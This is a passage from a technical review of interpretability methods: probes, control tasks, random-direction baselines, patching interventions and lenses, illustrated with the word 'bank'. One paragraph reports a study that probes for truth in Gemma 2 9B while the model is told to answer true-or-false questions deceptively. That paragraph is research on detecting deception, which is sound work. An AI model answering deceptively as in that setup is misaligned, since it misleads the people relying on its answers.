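*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies whether models represent the direction of cause and effect, includes several such tests in its definition of "encode". A hidden state encodes an answer only if a linear readout recovers it, the same readout gives the opposite answer for a minimally changed text, and two controls, a sham direction and a random one, stay at chance. A readout for "bank" would have to switch between "the central bank" and "the muddy bank". This is a good standard for information in the hidden state, but it deliberately leaves open whether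 the model's output reflects that information.

### Control tasks and random directions

A probe can be accurate because of what it learned in its own training. A linear probe on 768-dimensional vectors can fit any labels on up to 769 of them, unless the vectors have a special arrangement. Testing on new sentences detects most of this memorization, though it does not detect a probe that learned a real but irrelevant regularity, such as which words usually have which label.

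Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters for parts of speech. For their control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every context. They then trained probes on the first layer of ELMo to predict either the real tags or the random ones. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

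| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the real tags (97.3%), but it learned the random ones almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

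Low selectivity does not always mean that the probe itself learned the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different type of probe, which scored about 74% on random tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the information needed for a random task, because random tags depend on the word's identity, which hidden states contain.

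The original control doesn't work for a single ambiguous word, because every "bank" would get the same tag. A better control tests whether the probe is exploiting something other than the sense. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predicted which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would help a model when patched into a direct answer, and earlier states helped more often. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average advantage was 0.284, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

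For "bank", each cue word could be randomly assigned a label, so that every sentence with "deposit" or "river" gets label A and every sentence with "loan" or "muddy" gets label B. A probe that learned these labels as accurately as the real senses might only be recognizing the cue word. Testing it on cue words absent from its training data would help show whether it is.

Random directions provide a baseline for readouts that use a single direction. With five sentences for each sense, a direction unrelated to either sense will still separate the two groups perfectly about 0.8% of the time (2 in 252). Among 768 independent directions, about six would do so by chance, and a search for the best direction would find one of them.

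*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used random directions as a baseline in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A probe with access to the whole hidden state was perfectly accurate in all 32 layers, so it could not help locate where the model used the information. The researchers compared a readout along one direction with 22 random ones and found it informative from layer 0 to layer 15. Intervening along the same direction had the largest effect in layer 5, which the readout did not single out.

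### Svozil's held-out test

Svozil proposes a test that separates what all uses of a word have in common from what depends on the sense. It looks for a lexical anchor, a direction along which every occurrence of "bank" has the same reading. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and collect occurrences of the word with sense labels.
2. On some of them, fit a direction *r* and a single number *a*, so that the inner product of *r* with the hidden state *h* is close to *a* for every sense. Then freeze both.
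3. On the remaining occurrences, calculate the typical error, which is the square root of the average of (*r*·*h* − *a*)².
4. Compare this error with that of a model that allows a separate number for each sense, and with results for random directions.
5. Repeat the analysis while controlling for the word's initial lookup vector, its row in the embedding matrix.

A direction is an anchor if *a* is clearly not zero and using a separate number for each sense hardly reduces the error. With the simplified hidden states 3*f* + *s*₁ and 3*f* + *s*₂, where *s*₂ stands for the riverside sense, the reading along *f* is 3 both times. A single number, 3, fits perfectly, so *f* is an anchor. Along *s*₁ − *s*₂, rescaled to length 1, the readings are 0.71 and −0.71. The best single number, 0, leaves an error of 0.71, while separate numbers leave none, so the reading along this direction depends on the sense.

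Without the requirement that *a* not be zero, almost any random direction would look like an anchor. For these hidden states, a random direction in 768 dimensions would typically give a reading of about 0.11 in size, so *a* = 0 would fit it quite well.

The last step is needed because every "bank" starts from the same lookup vector. If *f* is just what remains of that vector, removing the vector's direction from the hidden states also removes the anchor. But suppose the model adds a second vector, 2*g*, for the same word in a later layer, where *g* has length 1 and is perpendicular to *f*. After the removal, the reading along *g* is still 2, so the lookup vector alone does not explain this anchor. However, later layers may also copy the lookup vector into other directions, and removing the original direction would miss those copies.

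Svozil proposes this test but reports no results from it. A positive result would identify a part of the vector that one should not read as a sense. If separate numbers for each sense fit much better on held-out occurrences, the direction meets condition 3, provided that the senses do not also differ in topic or grammar. The direction must still pass the tests for synonyms and for use.

### Available but not used

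A probe has its own weights, which are not part of the model, so it can extract a word's sense from a vector even if the model's later layers don't use the direction that the probe reads. A successful probe therefore shows that the vector contains information about the sense, but not that this information affects the model's output.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example from cases in which a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. This information did not determine the model's answer, though the model may have used it to some extent and given more weight to something else.

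The same problem can affect a probe whose direction does influence the model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B when the model had been told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely their directions matched the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

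They then removed different groups of features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed up to 27% of answers. On statements not used for the rankings, removing 28 such features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1.0% for random features. The difference between the first two groups is modest on new statements, but the features that best match the probe are not a reliable guide to what the model uses.

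Failure to read a feature does not prove that the model ignores it, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors for the objects changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from these vectors, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. Similarly, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could often read which category a concept belonged to in Qwen3 14B, but the directions it found gave only weak control over the model's predictions.

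Probing and intervention therefore test different things, and reading a vector as one sense requires both. The patching study of ambiguous words, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, includes the caveat that its swaps do not show whether a linear readout could recover the sense.

### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

An intervention can also change the output as predicted without revealing how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when researchers patch a single direction, replacing one vector's component along that direction with another's.

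A version with two coordinates shows the problem. The first coordinate is 1 when "bank" means a lender and −1 when it means a riverside, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for all ordinary text. If something made it positive, later layers would make "loan" more likely. The two hidden states are

lender = (1, 0)

riverside = (−1, 0)

Along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the lender vector has a value of 0.71 and the riverside vector has a value of −0.71, so the direction separates them perfectly. Giving the riverside vector the lender's value along this direction means adding (1, 1), which produces (0, 1). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model predicts "loan". The direction passes both a probing test and an intervention test, yet it combines information that the model never uses with a mechanism that ordinary text never activates.

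Patching each coordinate separately exposes the mistake. Changing the first from −1 to 1 has no effect on the output, and the second is 0 in both states, so patching it changes nothing. It also helps to check whether the model ever produces a vector like the patched one by itself, and it produces none like (0, 1). The paper found a real example in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

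Replacing a whole hidden state does not avoid every problem of this kind. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped hidden states between a base model and a fine-tuned version while the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In one pair of models, inserting the fine-tuned model's states at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, below the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04. Evidently, mixing two models' computations can produce behavior that neither model shows alone.

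An effect also has to be specific. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features shared by the probe and the model, 86 of the 90 changed answers in one test went from "true" to "false", whatever the correct answer was. They reasonably take this as evidence that the features support the answer "true". A similar one-sided effect could be misleading for "bank", because removing a general finance feature would make "loan" less likely not only after "bank" but also after "mortgage" and "interest". Condition 6 therefore requires comparisons with the riverside sense, with other financial words and with random changes of the same size.

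### When a lens helps to identify a sense

A lens has one direction for each token, and "bank" is the same token whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. If a lens returns "bank" for a hidden state, the result therefore identifies the word but not its sense. It also doesn't show whether the state represents the word just processed or the word the model is about to predict.

A list of other words can indicate the sense more clearly. For example, Minegishi and colleagues obtained a list for "space" in a text about astronauts, in which "gravity" and "shuttle" suggest outer space rather than a gap. But "shuttle" was also among the top seven tokens for the space between someone's teeth, with a score of 0.80 compared with 0.94 in the first list, so only "gravity" distinguished the two senses.

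A fairer test would use words chosen in advance, so that readers can't find a pattern in whichever words score highest. For example, it could compare the scores of "gravity", "orbit" and "astronaut" with those of "gap", "width" and "room" on new sentences. Even a consistent difference between the two groups could come from the topic or from likely next words rather than from the word's sense. The vectors in Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack models also produce readable word lists, but many of the vectors represent predictive roles rather than dictionary senses.

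A word's absence from the top words of a lens is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude continued a passage correctly in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the top words of the Jacobian lens. When a question before the same passage asked about its tense, "past" did appear, although Claude used the tense both times. A model could likewise distinguish "bank" as a lender from "bank" as a riverside without a word for either sense appearing in the lens.

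The lens reads only a small part of what a model represents about a concept. The researchers split vectors for various concepts into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variation. When they used the lens part to replace a concept the model was representing, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder. The lens part therefore strongly affects what the model can report, but this does not show that it matters as much for everything else the model does with the concept.

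Some odd words in a list come from the lens itself, so a strange word next to "river" and "shore" may have nothing to do with "bank". In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version of the Jacobian lens that discards groups of activations with poor readouts and filters out spurious tokens. Its developers found that some positions had produced very noisy gradients in the original version.

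### Three candidates for "bank"

The lender and riverside senses satisfy the first condition whichever vector one examines. The candidates differ on the other five:

| Condition | Static embedding | Middle-layer hidden state | Sparse autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context available | No | Only if the cue comes first, in a left-to-right model | Same as for the hidden state it comes from |
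| Separates senses of the same word | No, it never changes | Often, along a suitable direction | Some features do, many do not |
| Little interference | A common sense can hide a rare one | Depends on topic and other active features | Depends on the feature, which may also have gaps |
| Holds for new sentences and synonyms | Cannot identify the sense in a new sentence | Good results on new sentences in BERT, synonyms need a separate test | Needs testing for each feature |
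| Changing it affects only one sense | No, it affects every "bank" | Not if one replaces the whole vector | Possible, but needs testing |
| Justified reading | A mixture of senses | A sense among other things | One sense, if it passes every test |

The static embedding of "bank" can't be read as the sense of any particular occurrence, but it does contain information about the word's senses. Arora and colleagues checked this for real words as well as merged ones. They approximated each sense vector from WordNet's definition and example sentences, and found that the word vectors were quite close to the span of these sense vectors.

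A middle-layer hidden state can contain enough information to identify a word's sense, but the whole vector also represents the word form, its surroundings and the likely continuation. Replacing the vector changes the sense and all of these at once. A direction within the vector could meet the stricter standard of encoding only the sense, and the same tests would apply to it.

Of the ready-made vectors, only a sparse autoencoder feature could realistically have exactly one sense. The claim has to be about a specific feature, because one dictionary can contain features for the word "bank", for finance, for the lender sense and for names such as "Bank of England". Neither Minegishi and colleagues nor Ait Hou and Hwa ran all six tests on a single feature for "bank". If a feature has passed only the reading tests, it is accurate to say that it "detects the lender sense in these sentences", but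 calling it "the model's representation of a lender" claims more than those tests can show.
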